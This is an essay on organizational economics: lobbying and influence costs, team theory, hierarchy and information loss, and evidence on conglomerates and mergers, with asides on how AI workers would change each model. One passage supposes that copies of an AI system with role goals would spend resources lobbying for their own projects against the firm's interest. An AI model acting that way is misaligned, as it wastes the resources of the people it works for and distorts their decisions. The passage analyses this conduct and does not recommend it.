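Powell's *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices* (2012) compares the two situations directly. In his model, two managers depend on each other, and two decisions affect them both. Each manager lobbies in proportion to how much the two disagree and how many of the decisions the other controls. The cost of lobbying rises with the square of the amount of lobbying, because lobbying crowds out trivial tasks first and important ones later.

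Suppose there are two managers and two decisions, and each manager lobbies by 3 for every decision he doesn't control. If they control one decision each, each lobbies by 3 at a cost of 4.5, for a total of 9. If one manager controls both decisions, he has no reason to lobby, but the other lobbies by 6 at a cost of 18. Unified control doubles the waste in this example.

A merger may still be worthwhile if coordinating the decisions is important, or if one manager has far more at stake than the other. Powell found that the merged firm should then adopt more rigid rules than the separate firms would need. So large firms may look bureaucratic partly because they have more lobbying to suppress.

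### Why declining divisions lobby most

Managers have more reason to lobby when their jobs are at risk. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argued that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra lobbying in firms with several units. The managers of a failing division try to persuade headquarters not to shrink it. In the model, their lobbying fails and headquarters still invests efficiently, so the only loss is the time and effort spent on lobbying.

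Selling a failing division ends its managers' lobbying, because the old headquarters can no longer act on what they tell it. Suppose the division earns 20 a year inside the firm but would earn only 17 outside it, having lost some shared services. If the lobbying costs the firm 6 a year, selling the division creates a gain of 3 a year. Meyer and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why firms tend to sell units that perform badly, often to companies in related businesses. They expected less of this lobbying, or none, in an organisation with a narrower focus.

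A firm can discourage some lobbying without selling a division. Milgrom and Roberts describe universities that make each school cover its costs from its own revenue. Professors still complain that another school pays better, but they have less to gain from complaining because the university can't easily move money between schools.

In a model by Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006), a division manager who would suffer personally if the firm sold her division may entrench herself to make a sale less likely. A headquarters known to sell weak divisions may therefore face less lobbying over budgets but more manoeuvring to prevent a sale.

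### Why headquarters pays weak divisions in investment

If headquarters has to buy off a troublesome manager, investors would prefer that it pay him cash rather than build him a factory he shouldn't have. Scharfstein and Stein explained why a chief executive might build the factory anyway in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000).

In their model, a division manager divides his time between productive work and making himself attractive to other employers, for example by accepting needless speaking engagements. He enjoys running his division in proportion to its output. The manager of a strong division has a large budget and a lot to lose by neglecting his work, so he doesn't pursue outside offers. The manager of a weak division has little to lose, so he gets a better outside offer, which the chief executive has to match.

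She can match it with a higher salary or a bigger investment budget. The salary comes out of an operating budget that she could otherwise spend on things she likes, such as travel. The investment money has to go into one division or another, so it costs her much less to move some of it to the weak one. For each extra dollar she moves:

1. The firm loses the difference between what the dollar would earn in the strong division and what it earns in the weak one. She feels only a fraction c of that loss, because c is the share of output that she enjoys personally.
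2. The weak manager enjoys a fraction m of what the dollar earns in his division, so she can cut his salary by that much.

She stops when the two amounts are equal, if the manager isn't satisfied sooner. At that point

return in the strong division ÷ return in the weak division = 1 + m/c

If m and c are both 5 per cent, the ratio is 2, so the last dollar invested in the weak division earns half what it would have earned in the strong one. If she valued output as much as the investors do, c would be 1 and the ratio could not exceed 1.05.

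Scharfstein and Stein called the result a kind of "socialism", in which strong divisions subsidise weak ones. This subsidy requires the divisions to be unequal. If both are weak, taking money from one only creates a second unhappy manager, so the chief executive pays both in cash and invests efficiently. If both are middling, the managers may both get on with their work, or they may both seek outside offers because each fears losing investment to the other. Studies of divisional budgets have found patterns like the predicted subsidy, though other economists dispute how to interpret them.

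Breaking up the firm stops the subsidy, but a very weak division's manager still courts other employers, and his new chief executive pays him in cash instead. This is less encouraging than the account by Meyer and colleagues, in which a sale can end the lobbying. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a break-up can end the lobbying only in a middling division, where the manager stops because he no longer has to fear losing investment to another division.

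### When the managers share a goal

Suppose the two managers competing for the budget are goal-aligned. Each unit of lobbying now reduces the firm's total by one and gets neither of them anything they want, so neither lobbies. If the firm earns 20 when A gets the budget and 16 when B does, and B knows this, B recommends A.

The other models give the same result. Lobbying falls to zero in Gibbons's version when b is zero, and in Powell's when the managers agree about what to do. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, aligning only the chief executive nearly ends the distorted investment, but weak managers still chase outside offers. If the managers are aligned as well, they stop doing so because they no longer try to extract more from the firm.

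The defensive rules also become unnecessary, but if headquarters can't tell whether its managers are aligned, it may keep making the divisions take turns and go on losing 2 a year.

Lobbying returns if each agent has a role goal instead, as when two copies of one AI system each try to make their own project succeed. Each side in this contest spends a quarter of what winning is worth to it, so if winning the budget is worth 12 to each copy, each will spend 3, as the human managers did. Even if winning were worth only 2, each would still spend 0.5 on lobbying.

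Rewarding an agent on its division's measured results causes similar trouble if it can improve the measure without improving the division. Gibbons cites Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Take the earlier manager whose effort e produced 10e at a cost of e²/2, for a surplus of 50. Suppose he can also put effort into making the division look good, with the same cost and the same effect on its measured result as real work. The firm does best by paying him half of the measured result. He then puts 5 into real work and 5 into appearances. The work produces 50 and the two kinds of effort cost 12.5 each, so the surplus falls by half, to 25.

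Managers who share the firm's goals but have different evidence will still compete for headquarters' attention. Suppose A and B each know something in favour of their own project, and hearing each of them takes time worth 0.5. The firm spends 1, but if this lets it choose the project that earns 20, it gains 2 over taking turns. The time spent listening is an information cost rather than a lobbying cost, because the managers would report evidence against their own projects just as readily. This cost can still become large if hundreds of units report to one centre with limited attention.

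Sincere disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose a manager in Gibbons's model wants exactly what headquarters wants, but before seeing any report he rates the project 6 higher than headquarters does, and neither will defer to the other. With w at one half, he expects headquarters to invest 3 too little. If he is willing to exaggerate for the good of the firm, he will exaggerate by 3, as much as the manager who wanted 3 extra for himself, and at the same cost of 4.5. Headquarters would do better to hear the reasons for his optimism, but that takes more of its time, and he may not be able to put them all into words.

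## Models of firms whose members share one goal

*Team theory* is the economics of organisations whose members all want the same thing. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed it from the 1950s onwards. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Common beliefs rule out even the sincere disagreement that led the optimistic manager to exaggerate, so any losses a team suffers are information costs.

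In the formal version, each member i sees a signal yᵢ about the state of the world x and then chooses an action aᵢ. All members want to maximise the expected value of the same payoff, ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ). They agree in advance on a rule for each member, which states what to do after every possible signal. An economist can work out the best rules for two ways of distributing information and compare the results. Garicano and Prat (2011) surveyed this literature in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* and thought its main weakness was that it gives the benefit of each arrangement but not the cost. Later models supply the cost by describing how people read, learn and talk to each other.

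More accurate information can't hurt a team whose members share one goal, because the member who receives it can always ignore it. It can hurt when interests differ, as in Crémer's model of the kinder owner, where the manager works less hard because the owner knows how able he is.

### Two units and a centre

Suppose a company sells a product in two countries. Each unit picks a design, which we can describe with a number, a₁ or a₂. The customers in each country have an ideal design, θ₁ or θ₂. The two ideals are independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. The company's loss is

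(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)²

The first two terms are the cost of disappointing local customers, and the last is the cost of making two different designs.

Each unit knows only its own customers. If both units matched their customers' ideals exactly, the first two terms would be zero, but the last would average 2. Always choosing 0 would also give an expected loss of 2, all of it from the first two terms. The best rule is to go halfway, with a₁ = θ₁/2 and a₂ = θ₂/2. Each of the first two terms then averages ¼ and the last averages ½, for an expected loss of 1.

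A centre that knew both ideals would move each design a third of the way towards the other country's ideal. That gives an expected loss of 2/3, the lowest possible when the two countries' customers want different things.

Now suppose the centre learns about customers only from reports, which keep a share r of the variance in each ideal. A perfect report has an r of 1 and a useless one has an r of 0. The centre can't respond to what the reports leave out, which costs it 2(1 − r), and it loses another 2r/3 on the part it can see. Its expected loss is therefore

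2 − 4r/3

The centre's loss is below 1, the units' loss when they act alone, only if r exceeds 3/4. With an r of 0.6, the centre would lose 1.2, so the units would do better alone even though nobody involved is selfish. The threshold depends on how much the designs need to match. The reports would need to keep only 44 per cent of the variance if a mismatch caused three times as much loss, but 96 per cent if it caused a quarter as much.

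The company can do better than either by having the centre circulate the reports and leave the decisions to the units. Each unit follows the plan that the shared reports imply, and adjusts halfway for anything it knows that its report left out. The expected loss is 1 − r/3, which is 0.8 when r is 0.6. This loss is never higher than when the units decide without seeing the reports, and central control matches it only when the reports are perfect.

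So selective intervention works in a team, at least when reports are free. The centre doesn't have to worry that the units will slant their reports or abuse their discretion. But the gain is only r/3, which is at most 1/3, so the units should work alone if writing and reading the reports costs more than r/3. A centre that wrongly believed its reports were perfect would also see no reason to leave the decisions with the units.

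Faster workers would raise r and reduce the time each report takes. The units would then have more reason to share information, and it would matter less who made the final decision.

This example is easy to solve because simple rules are optimal. Radner showed that this is true whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here, and the unknowns follow normal distributions. But John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general team problem is NP-hard, according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. A shared goal doesn't make the best plan easy to find, and faster computers only raise the size of the problems that can be solved. Separate firms don't find the best plan either.

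### Losses between layers

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, developed a theory, which he later questioned, that messages degrade as they pass through layers of management. Information is lost because each extra layer copies the message again, and because a busy chief executive can't absorb everything about the new parts of the firm without giving up detail about the old ones. Williamson said this loss would exist "even if the objectives are perfectly consonant", and would be greater if they were not, in a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*.

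Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A firm with n levels has n − 1 handoffs between the top and the bottom, so the bottom level carries out a fraction αⁿ⁻¹ of the top's intentions. If α is 0.9, the bottom level of a six-level firm carries out about 59 per cent of them.

If every manager supervises s people, the firm has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers. Williamson's formula for its profit is

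m(αs)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀sⁿ/(s − β)

where m is the price of a unit of output less materials, w₀ is a production worker's wage, and β is how many times more each level earns than the one below. The wage bill per production worker is the same at any size, but output per production worker shrinks with every level. Suppose a worker who carried out the top's intentions perfectly would produce 100, the wage bill comes to 50 per production worker, and each manager supervises ten people.

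| Handoffs | Production workers | Output per worker | Profit per worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 72.9 | 22.9 | 22,900 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59.0 | 9.0 | 904,900 |
| 6 | 1 million | 53.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 million |
| 7 | 10 million | 47.8 | −2.2 | −21.7 million |

The firm should stop at six handoffs and a million workers. If 95 per cent survived each handoff instead of 90, it should stop at thirteen handoffs and ten trillion workers, a limit no firm would ever reach.

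The table also shows why Williamson came to doubt this explanation. An owner with a million workers earns 3.1 million by directing them all from the top, but would earn 40 million by leaving them in 100,000 independent teams of ten.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, criticised the theory on different grounds. They took the loss of control to be shirking, and argued that whether it limits a firm's size depends on how managers supervise. If employees know when they are being watched, they can slack off the rest of the time, and the losses build up from level to level and may limit the firm's size. If they can't tell, they have to work all the time, and the height of the hierarchy sets no limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a later mathematical refutation. The dispute hardly matters for workers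 who share the firm's goal, since they work whether or not anyone is watching. But they can still misunderstand an order, which surprise inspections don't prevent.

Other economists who modelled hierarchies disagreed about whether hierarchy limits firm size at all. Martin Beckmann found in 1960 that managers' wages rise only about in proportion to firm size, and Yingyi Qian found in 1994 that profit keeps rising with size despite the loss of control, according to Goubko and Mishin's review in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*. Their own model gives a limit for some plausible parameter values but not for others.

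Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn take the most pessimistic view. They simulated a boss and a worker who are completely honest with each other. The boss needs information to ask good questions, and the worker's answers are only as useful as the questions. In the first version, the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and the boss's control fluctuated without collapsing. They thought this unrealistic, so they raised the questions' quality to the power 1.2, which made the answers deteriorate faster than the questions. Control then collapsed in a vicious circle. They concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, but a result that depends on changing one exponent is weak evidence for such a general claim.

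Using AI workers changes the parameter α. A computer can copy a message exactly, and the controller can send the same order to every worker directly, so the wording of an order need not degrade. Workers may still misread it, but their misreadings don't accumulate from level to level. Sending information up is harder, because nobody at the top can read a million full reports, so somebody has to leave things out.

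### Attention and delay

Geanakoplos and Milgrom, in *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*, set aside conflicting objectives and studied a firm that divides resources among units whose costs it doesn't know exactly. In Garicano and Prat's account of the model, each manager receives resources from her superior and splits them among her subordinates. She learns more about a unit's costs if she is abler or studies it longer, but her time is limited. The firm hires several managers so that more time goes into each decision.

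In the two-country example, suppose that t hours spent on a unit's reports give the centre a share t/(t + 1) of the variance. The centre then needs more than three hours per unit to do better than units that decide alone, so a manager with 40 hours a week could run at most six pairs of units. This limit rises in proportion to reading speed, so a manager who read ten times as fast could run 66 pairs.

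Copying the manager removes the limit if the pairs are independent of each other. If all the units have to fit together, however, the copies have to share information, and reading it takes attention too. Geanakoplos and Milgrom also found that firms hire few managers both when managers are not good enough to be worth their wages and when they are so good that a handful can find all the possible savings.

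Radner, Timothy Van Zandt and others studied how long an organisation takes to process its information. Their models use tasks that people can divide among themselves before combining the results, such as adding a long list of numbers. Suppose a decision depends on four reports and each takes an hour to read.

- One person reads all four. This takes four hours, and four hours of work.
- Two people read two reports each, and then one reads the other's summary. This takes three hours, but five hours of work.
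- Two people read two reports each, and a boss reads both summaries. This takes four hours and six hours of work, but the team can start on a new batch every two hours.

Radner found that the fastest arrangements look like the second one. They are lopsided, and even the person at the top reads raw reports, because waiting for summaries would waste time. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont considered firms that constantly receive new reports and want to process as many as possible. Their solution is the third arrangement, which is closer to an ordinary hierarchy. Each person specialises in one type of message, and the boss doesn't have to read the raw reports.

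Extra readers reduce the delay, but only up to a point. With as many readers as can help, 1,024 reports take 11 hours and about a million take 21. Each doubling of the number of reports adds an hour, because someone has to combine the last two summaries. A firm that could copy its workers for free would still face this delay. Faster reading would shorten every step but not change how the number of steps grows.

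In Van Zandt's later models, delay matters because conditions keep changing while managers process reports, so a slow organisation acts on outdated information. Garicano and Prat add that firms in a more turbulent environment should have fewer layers, since combining information perfectly is of little use once it is out of date.

Suppose each of the two countries sends two reports, and a report loses a tenth of its remaining value every hour. Even the fastest team takes three hours, by which time r has fallen to 0.73 and the centre loses 1.03, so the units should decide for themselves. If the same team read ten times as fast, r would be 0.97 and the centre would lose only 0.71. But r depends on how fast the team reads relative to how fast conditions change. If customers and suppliers also used fast AI workers, and conditions changed ten times as quickly, r would be back at 0.73.

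### Knowing who to ask

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, a hierarchy means that not everyone has to learn to solve every problem. Problems arrive at random, some common and some rare. Production workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned more and spends all her time answering questions. Learning about rare problems is worthwhile for her because she can use the knowledge for the whole team. Garicano and Prat quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, saying in 1924 that he worked on exceptions, "not on routine or petty details".

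If answering a question takes a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, the number of workers one manager can support is

1 / (h × share of problems the workers can't solve)

A manager can support 50 workers if h is 0.1 and workers can solve 80 per cent of their problems. The number rises to 100 if questions take half as long or workers learn to solve 90 per cent.

Easier learning and easier communication both generally let the organisation grow, but they have opposite effects on who decides. When knowledge is easier to acquire, workers learn more and ask for help less, so their superiors intervene less often. Easier communication has the opposite effect, because workers ask their superiors instead of learning for themselves. Someone who expects technology to make firms less hierarchical therefore has to say whether it will make learning or communication easier.

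If a firm can copy its workers, it can train them at much lower cost by teaching one and copying the result. Every worker can then know what the best expert knows. If expert workers need no more computing time than simple ones, the firm no longer has a reason to use this type of hierarchy. If they need more, the firm should still give routine problems to simple workers and pass only the hard ones up. In either case, copying doesn't give workers current information about their own branch, such as what happened there that morning.

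### Specialised codes

People who work together develop a shorthand that outsiders find hard to follow. Crémer, Garicano and Andrea Prat modelled this in 2007 with a salesman who describes each customer's problem to an engineer. The salesman and engineer can learn only a few words, and the engineer takes longer to find out what is wrong when the word is vaguer. They therefore do best with precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

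If a firm has two such pairs and each sees a different mix of problems, separate codes describe each pair's problems more precisely, so the engineers waste less time. A shared code is less precise, but it lets a salesman with too many customers send one to the other pair's engineer.

In Garicano and Prat's simplified version, each salesman finds no customer with probability p, two with probability p, and otherwise one. In the most lopsided case, where one pair mostly gets problems that the other rarely sees, and when diagnosis costs are fairly high, a shared code is worthwhile only if p exceeds about a third. If diagnosis costs fall by a fifth, the threshold drops to about a quarter, so lower diagnosis costs favour closer integration. The firm can also hire a boss who knows both codes and translates between them. This makes sense when diagnosis costs are high enough to justify separate codes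 but not so high that they rule out cooperation.

Codes also take time to change. In the survey *Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (1997) draws on earlier work by Kenneth Arrow to argue that codes make firms more rigid as they age. A merger forces two groups to reconcile their codes, and laboratory experiments with people have reproduced this difficulty.

AI workers would change two parameters here, the number of words they can learn and how much effort translation takes. Copies of one model start with the same language. They can also pass on their complete working state without translating it, as Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out in *Organizing Intelligence*. In the model they present, firm size has no ceiling once workers coordinate well enough. However, reading another worker's complete state still takes time, and today's teams of AI agents often lose context when they hand over work. AI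 workers might well not need separate codes, but they would still have to summarise.

### Adapting and fitting together

A common language doesn't guarantee that every message arrives. Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos modelled the consequences in 2006. In their firm, each task has to suit its local conditions, and other tasks have to fit in with it. Whoever is in charge of a task sees the local conditions and tries to tell the others, but some messages fail and the sender can't tell which. The best rule is to respond to a fraction

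1 / (1 + cmq)

of any local change, where c is the importance of coordination relative to adaptation, m is the number of other tasks in other people's hands, and q is the chance that a message fails.

If c is 1 and there is one other task and no communication, the fraction is one half, as in the two-country example. With ten other tasks and no communication, it falls to one eleventh. If nine messages in ten get through, it returns to one half. With 100 other tasks, 99 messages in 100 have to get through for the fraction to reach one half. Better communication therefore lets the firm connect more tasks, but a firm that uses all the improvement to grow becomes no more adaptable.

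The firm can instead give each worker more tasks, so that fewer messages are necessary, but people do better when they specialise. Dessein and Santos found that firms in unpredictable surroundings should still use broad jobs and a lot of communication, while firms in stable surroundings should use narrow jobs, little communication and fixed routines.

AI workers could lower q, and they might also lose less by not specialising. One worker that could design, build and sell a product would have nobody to coordinate with, which would remove the limit for any project small enough for one worker. Larger projects would still have to be divided among workers, so q would still matter for them.

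Copying also has a disadvantage in this literature, because copies are as similar as workers can be. In 2002, Prat found that a firm should hire workers who see the world in the same way when their actions have to match, as in an army, but not when they are searching for something, because workers who see things differently make different mistakes.

In 1986, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared ways of approving projects. Suppose an evaluator accepts a good project 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent of the time. If two evaluators judge independently and both must approve, the firm accepts 64 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of bad ones. If either can approve a project alone, it accepts 96 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones. Separate firms resemble the second arrangement, because an inventor whom one firm turns down can try another. A single firm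 could copy this by letting any of several units approve a project. But if the evaluators are copies that always reach the same verdict, both arrangements accept 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, the same as one evaluator alone. Faster workers don't solve this problem, though workers with different training or evidence might.

### Prices in a firm that owns everything

These models assume that an organisation knows what its inputs are worth. In 1920, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state would not know this. If the state owns all the mines, factories and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and planners can't tell which way of making something is cheapest. Murray Rothbard later applied this *calculation argument* to private firms. A carmaker that owns a steel mill can set the transfer price of its steel by looking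 up what other mills charge, but if it buys every other mill and every other user of steel, there is no market price to look up.

Suppose a car door takes either 20 kilograms of steel or 10 kilograms of aluminium. If steel costs $1 a kilogram and aluminium costs $3, the steel door is cheaper, at $20 against $30. Without those prices, an engineer, however loyal, knows the weights but not whether the steel would be more useful in a bridge or the aluminium in an aeroplane. The firm still sells cars to the public, so it knows what a car is worth, but it has to work backwards from the car's price to the value of steel in all its possible uses.

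Lange replied that planners could set prices themselves. They would announce a price for steel, for example, ask each unit how much it would use at that price, then raise the price if there was a shortage or lower it if there was a surplus. In a human bureaucracy, managers who care about their own budgets have reason to give false answers. Lange's scheme is more workable with goal-aligned managers because they don't have that incentive.

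A planner with enough computing power might not need the rounds of questions. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, observed that if information cost nothing to send, the firm might as well send it all to one place and find the best allocation in a single calculation. That calculation would also give the value of an extra kilogram of steel. Arrow complained that economists usually looked for schemes that reach the perfect allocation while sending as little information as possible. That approach makes sense only if information costs almost nothing. When it is expensive, the firm should accept a less than perfect allocation.

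Arrow's own example shows what a team can do without communicating. A factory needs a tonne each of two materials to make one unit of its product. Each material has its own manager, who knows only how much of that material there is. Suppose each supply is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tonnes, and a tonne of either material is worth a quarter of a unit of the product in another use. If one manager sends more than the other, the excess is wasted. If both managers knew both supplies, each would send an amount equal to the smaller one. Arrow proved that, without communication, each should send the whole supply up to a fixed limit and put anything above that limit to its other use.

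His formula gives a ceiling of 50 tonnes in this case. Compared with shutting the factory, the rule gains 10.4 units on average, sending everything would gain 8.3, and full information would gain 16.7. The firm should be willing to give up as much as 6.3 units to get full information instead of using the rule. Prices can sometimes save on communication, but they would not here, because the managers would reveal their whole supply as soon as the planner announced the first price.

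Hayek's objection is harder to answer. In a 1945 passage that Garicano and Prat cite, he described the relevant knowledge as "dispersed bits of incomplete and often contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Some of it is hard to put into words, and some doesn't exist until somebody tries something, so even a loyal manager can't report the cost of a process that nobody has used.

AI workers would weaken part of this objection. If a worker can't explain what it has learned, the firm can copy the worker. Trying out a new process may also become cheaper, and one owner could pay for many rival attempts, as separate firms do now. But much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind belongs to customers and suppliers, or concerns conditions that change before anyone can report them. A firm of any size has to let people on the spot make the decisions that depend on such knowledge, using internal prices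 as a guide.

Internal prices can still be wrong, and a firm that owned everything would have no outside prices to check them against. If it left a few steel mills and a few of their customers independent, their deals would produce a price it could use. But the firm's actions would strongly affect such a small market, so the price would partly reflect the firm's own mistakes.

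## Statistical studies of firm size, mergers and divisional budgets

Lobbying models and team models give different reasons why a firm should do worse as it becomes larger or more varied. Many economists have found such a loss in data on hundreds or thousands of firms, though critics attribute some of it to poor data and unfair comparisons. It is much harder to tell whether conflicting interests or limited information caused the loss.

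### Bureaucratic costs in 784 manufacturers

If size had no disadvantages, large firms should have taken over the rest of the economy by now. Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006), in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, collected evidence that this had not happened in American manufacturing. By one measure, industrial concentration rose only from 35 per cent in 1947 to 37 per cent in 1982. Employment at large manufacturers fell from 16 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1994, while total private employment grew from 99 to 123 million.

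Other measures show a different trend. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann used tax statistics to show that the largest 1 per cent of American corporations held about 70 per cent of corporate assets in the 1930s and 97 per cent in the 2010s. Canbäck (2004) remarked in *Diseconomies of Scale in Large Corporations* that no American business had more than a million employees. Walmart, which had 910,000 employees in 1998, has since passed two million, so the limit on firm size, whatever its cause, has moved.

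Canbäck and his co-authors also tested directly for four kinds of bureaucratic cost that Williamson had described in 1975, using a sample of 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million in 1998. Company accounts don't show these costs, so the researchers chose a measurable stand-in for each. They then used structural equation modelling, which estimates many relationships at once, to see how the stand-ins related to growth over five years and to profitability.

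| Suspected cost | Stand-in | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienated employees | Unit labour cost | −0.13 | not in final model |
| Insulated managers | Executives' tenure and the company's age | −0.51 | −0.70 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | not in final model | −0.39 |
| Distorted communication | Number of levels in the hierarchy | not in final model | −0.18 |

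The estimates are in standard deviations. A firm whose managers were one standard deviation more insulated than average grew about half a standard deviation more slowly. The estimates for weak incentives and for the effect of insulated managers on growth are statistically strong, while the −0.13 and the −0.70 are borderline. The −0.18 for communication could easily be chance, since an estimate at least that far from zero would occur about one time in five if there were no true effect.

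Large firms also had economies of scale, which raised their profits. Canbäck concluded that bureaucracy mainly slows a large firm's growth and does less harm to its profitability.

The stand-ins are too crude to show that conflicting interests matter and lost information doesn't. The results seem to support that conclusion because insulated managers and weak incentives are mostly problems of what people want, and the one stand-in for lost information had no clear effect. But old companies tend to be in old industries, which grow slowly however good their managers are. Research spending differs between a drug company and a steelmaker for reasons that have nothing to do with incentives. And firms choose how many levels to have. If each firm adds a level only when the extra supervision is worth the lost detail, firms with many levels need not perform worse, even though information is lost at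 every level.

The study's link between size and bureaucracy has a similar weakness. The estimated effect of size on the four costs combined was 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. But the combined factor explained 88 per cent of the variation in the number of levels, 35 per cent of the variation in managers' insularity, and only 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in research spending and labour cost. So the 0.92 mostly reflects the taller hierarchies of bigger firms, and height was the one feature that did no measurable harm. *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, a shorter paper by Canbäck, Samouel and Price on the same firms, lists the harm from distorted communication as confirmed, apparently because it merges the four costs into one factor. The finding on information therefore depends on how the researchers set up the model.

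The data also all come from a single year, so the study can't follow a firm as it grows. To do that, economists have studied mergers, which change a firm's size and ownership on a known date.

### Research after a merger

A simple comparison of merged and unmerged firms would be misleading, because a conglomerate (a firm with several unrelated businesses) might buy a company that has just had its one big idea. The company's research would then decline no matter who owned it.

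Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, got around this by comparing companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose friendly mergers had collapsed. He used news reports to keep only the collapses unrelated to the target's research, such as those around the stock market crash of 1987. He then counted each company's patents and measured their novelty by how often later patents cited them.

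The novelty of the acquired companies' patents fell by about 60 per cent relative to the companies that stayed independent. For example, if both groups had started at 10 citations per patent and the independent companies had stayed there, the acquired ones would have dropped to 4. The fall came from diversifying mergers, in which the buyer and the target were in different businesses. Other mergers did not lead to this fall, so the disruption of being taken over can't be the whole explanation. The fall was larger when the buyer already moved a lot of investment money between its divisions.

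Seru then followed individual inventors. They left at about the same rate in both groups, but the average inventor's work at an acquired company had less than half the impact it had before. Most of the loss came from inventors who stayed, whereas in Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil and Minerals the specialists left.

His explanation combines all three families of cost. Headquarters can't easily judge a novel project, so a division's researchers can slant their reports on it, and they have reason to because headquarters might move their money elsewhere. Senior managers know this, so they avoid novel projects. Conglomerates with more novel research tended to let divisions control their own research budgets, according to the abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter*.

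Seru found no difference between the groups in the buyers' market value or accounting performance around the merger. Buyers entered more alliances and joint ventures afterwards, and those that did so accounted for about 40 per cent of the fall in novelty. Some of the novel research may therefore have moved to a separate organisation instead of disappearing. Moving it makes sense if headquarters can't convince its own researchers that it will leave them alone.

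Koh, Wang and You (2020) used a similar comparison and confirmed that acquired companies became less innovative, but found that research productivity rose in the buyers and in the combined firms. Looking only at the target therefore overstates the harm to innovation. They also found that conglomerates got more innovation from less research spending than single-business firms did, particularly when the divisions used related technologies or a senior executive coordinated their research.

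Citations may also understate what an acquired laboratory is worth to its new owner. In *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, Bena, Erel and colleagues analysed the text of patents by the same inventors before and after mergers, and found that the inventors' work became 29 to 47 per cent more specific to the buyer's inventions. A buyer could want a component to fit its own products better, but other companies would have little reason to cite that work.

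Some mergers have coincided with large increases in invention. Around 1900, a wave of mergers created many of America's industrial giants, mostly by combining competitors. Creanza compared the merged firms with unmerged firms in the same broad area of technology and found that the merged firms' patenting rose about fourfold and their breakthroughs sixfold. These firms mostly stayed in one line of business, so the result doesn't contradict Seru's.

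The evidence on who should control research inside a firm is also mixed. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) cite earlier studies in which firms with centralised research searched more broadly, had more influence on later inventions and produced more patents per dollar. This seems to conflict with Seru's finding about divisional budgets. One possible explanation is that a central laboratory with a secure budget avoids the yearly competition for money that a divisional laboratory faces when headquarters controls the funds.

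### The diversification discount

Another way to test whether unified control destroys value is to compare a conglomerate's market value with what its divisions would be worth as independent firms. Suppose a conglomerate has two divisions, each with sales of $100 million. Independent firms in the first division's industry are worth 1.5 times their sales, and those in the second's are worth 0.5 times. Separately, the divisions should be worth about $150 million and $50 million, or $200 million together. If the stock market values the conglomerate at $181 million, it trades at a discount of nearly 10 per cent.

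In *The Cost of Diversity*, Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) found that diversified firms were worth 9.6 per cent less on average than comparable single-business firms, though quite a few were worth more. They used company accounts from 1979 to 1993 that report each division, or segment, separately. The data covered 108,050 segment-years and excluded financial firms and firms with sales below $20 million, according to *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary.

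Rajan and his co-authors tried to explain the variation. In their model, a division manager can either cooperate with the other division or look after his own. Their example is a company that sells perfume and handbags under the Gucci name. Both divisions gain if both protect the brand's reputation for quality, but the perfume manager could cheapen the product and show a higher profit this year. Headquarters can't simply order him to cooperate. When the two divisions have similar resources and prospects, cooperation is easy to sustain, and headquarters can move money to whichever has the better projects. When one is much stronger, its manager has less to gain from cooperating. Headquarters then has to make the divisions more equal by moving money from the strong one to the weak one, because the company loses less from the bad investment than it would from the quarrel.

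The model therefore predicts that the mix of divisions matters more than the number. In the data, firms whose divisions differed more in size and prospects put more money into the wrong divisions and traded at a larger discount.

Critics questioned whether diversification causes the discount. Suppose a firm worth $100 million, the same as its peers, buys a company worth $80 million whose peers are worth $100 million. The merged firm is worth $180 million against a benchmark of $200 million, a discount of 10 per cent, although the merger destroyed no value. John Graham, Michael Lemmon and Jack Wolf showed in 2002 that buyers tend to acquire companies that already trade at a discount. In the same year, José Campa and Simi Kedia found that the discount shrank, and sometimes became a premium, once they accounted for firms choosing whether to diversify.

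Belén Villalonga addressed both the problem of choice and the problem of data in 2004. In one paper, she matched firms that diversified with similar firms that had not, and the discount largely disappeared. In another, she replaced the segments that companies report with census records of what each of their sites does. Companies have much freedom in grouping their businesses into segments, so two firms with the same activities can look very different in their accounts. With the census data, diversified firms traded at a premium.

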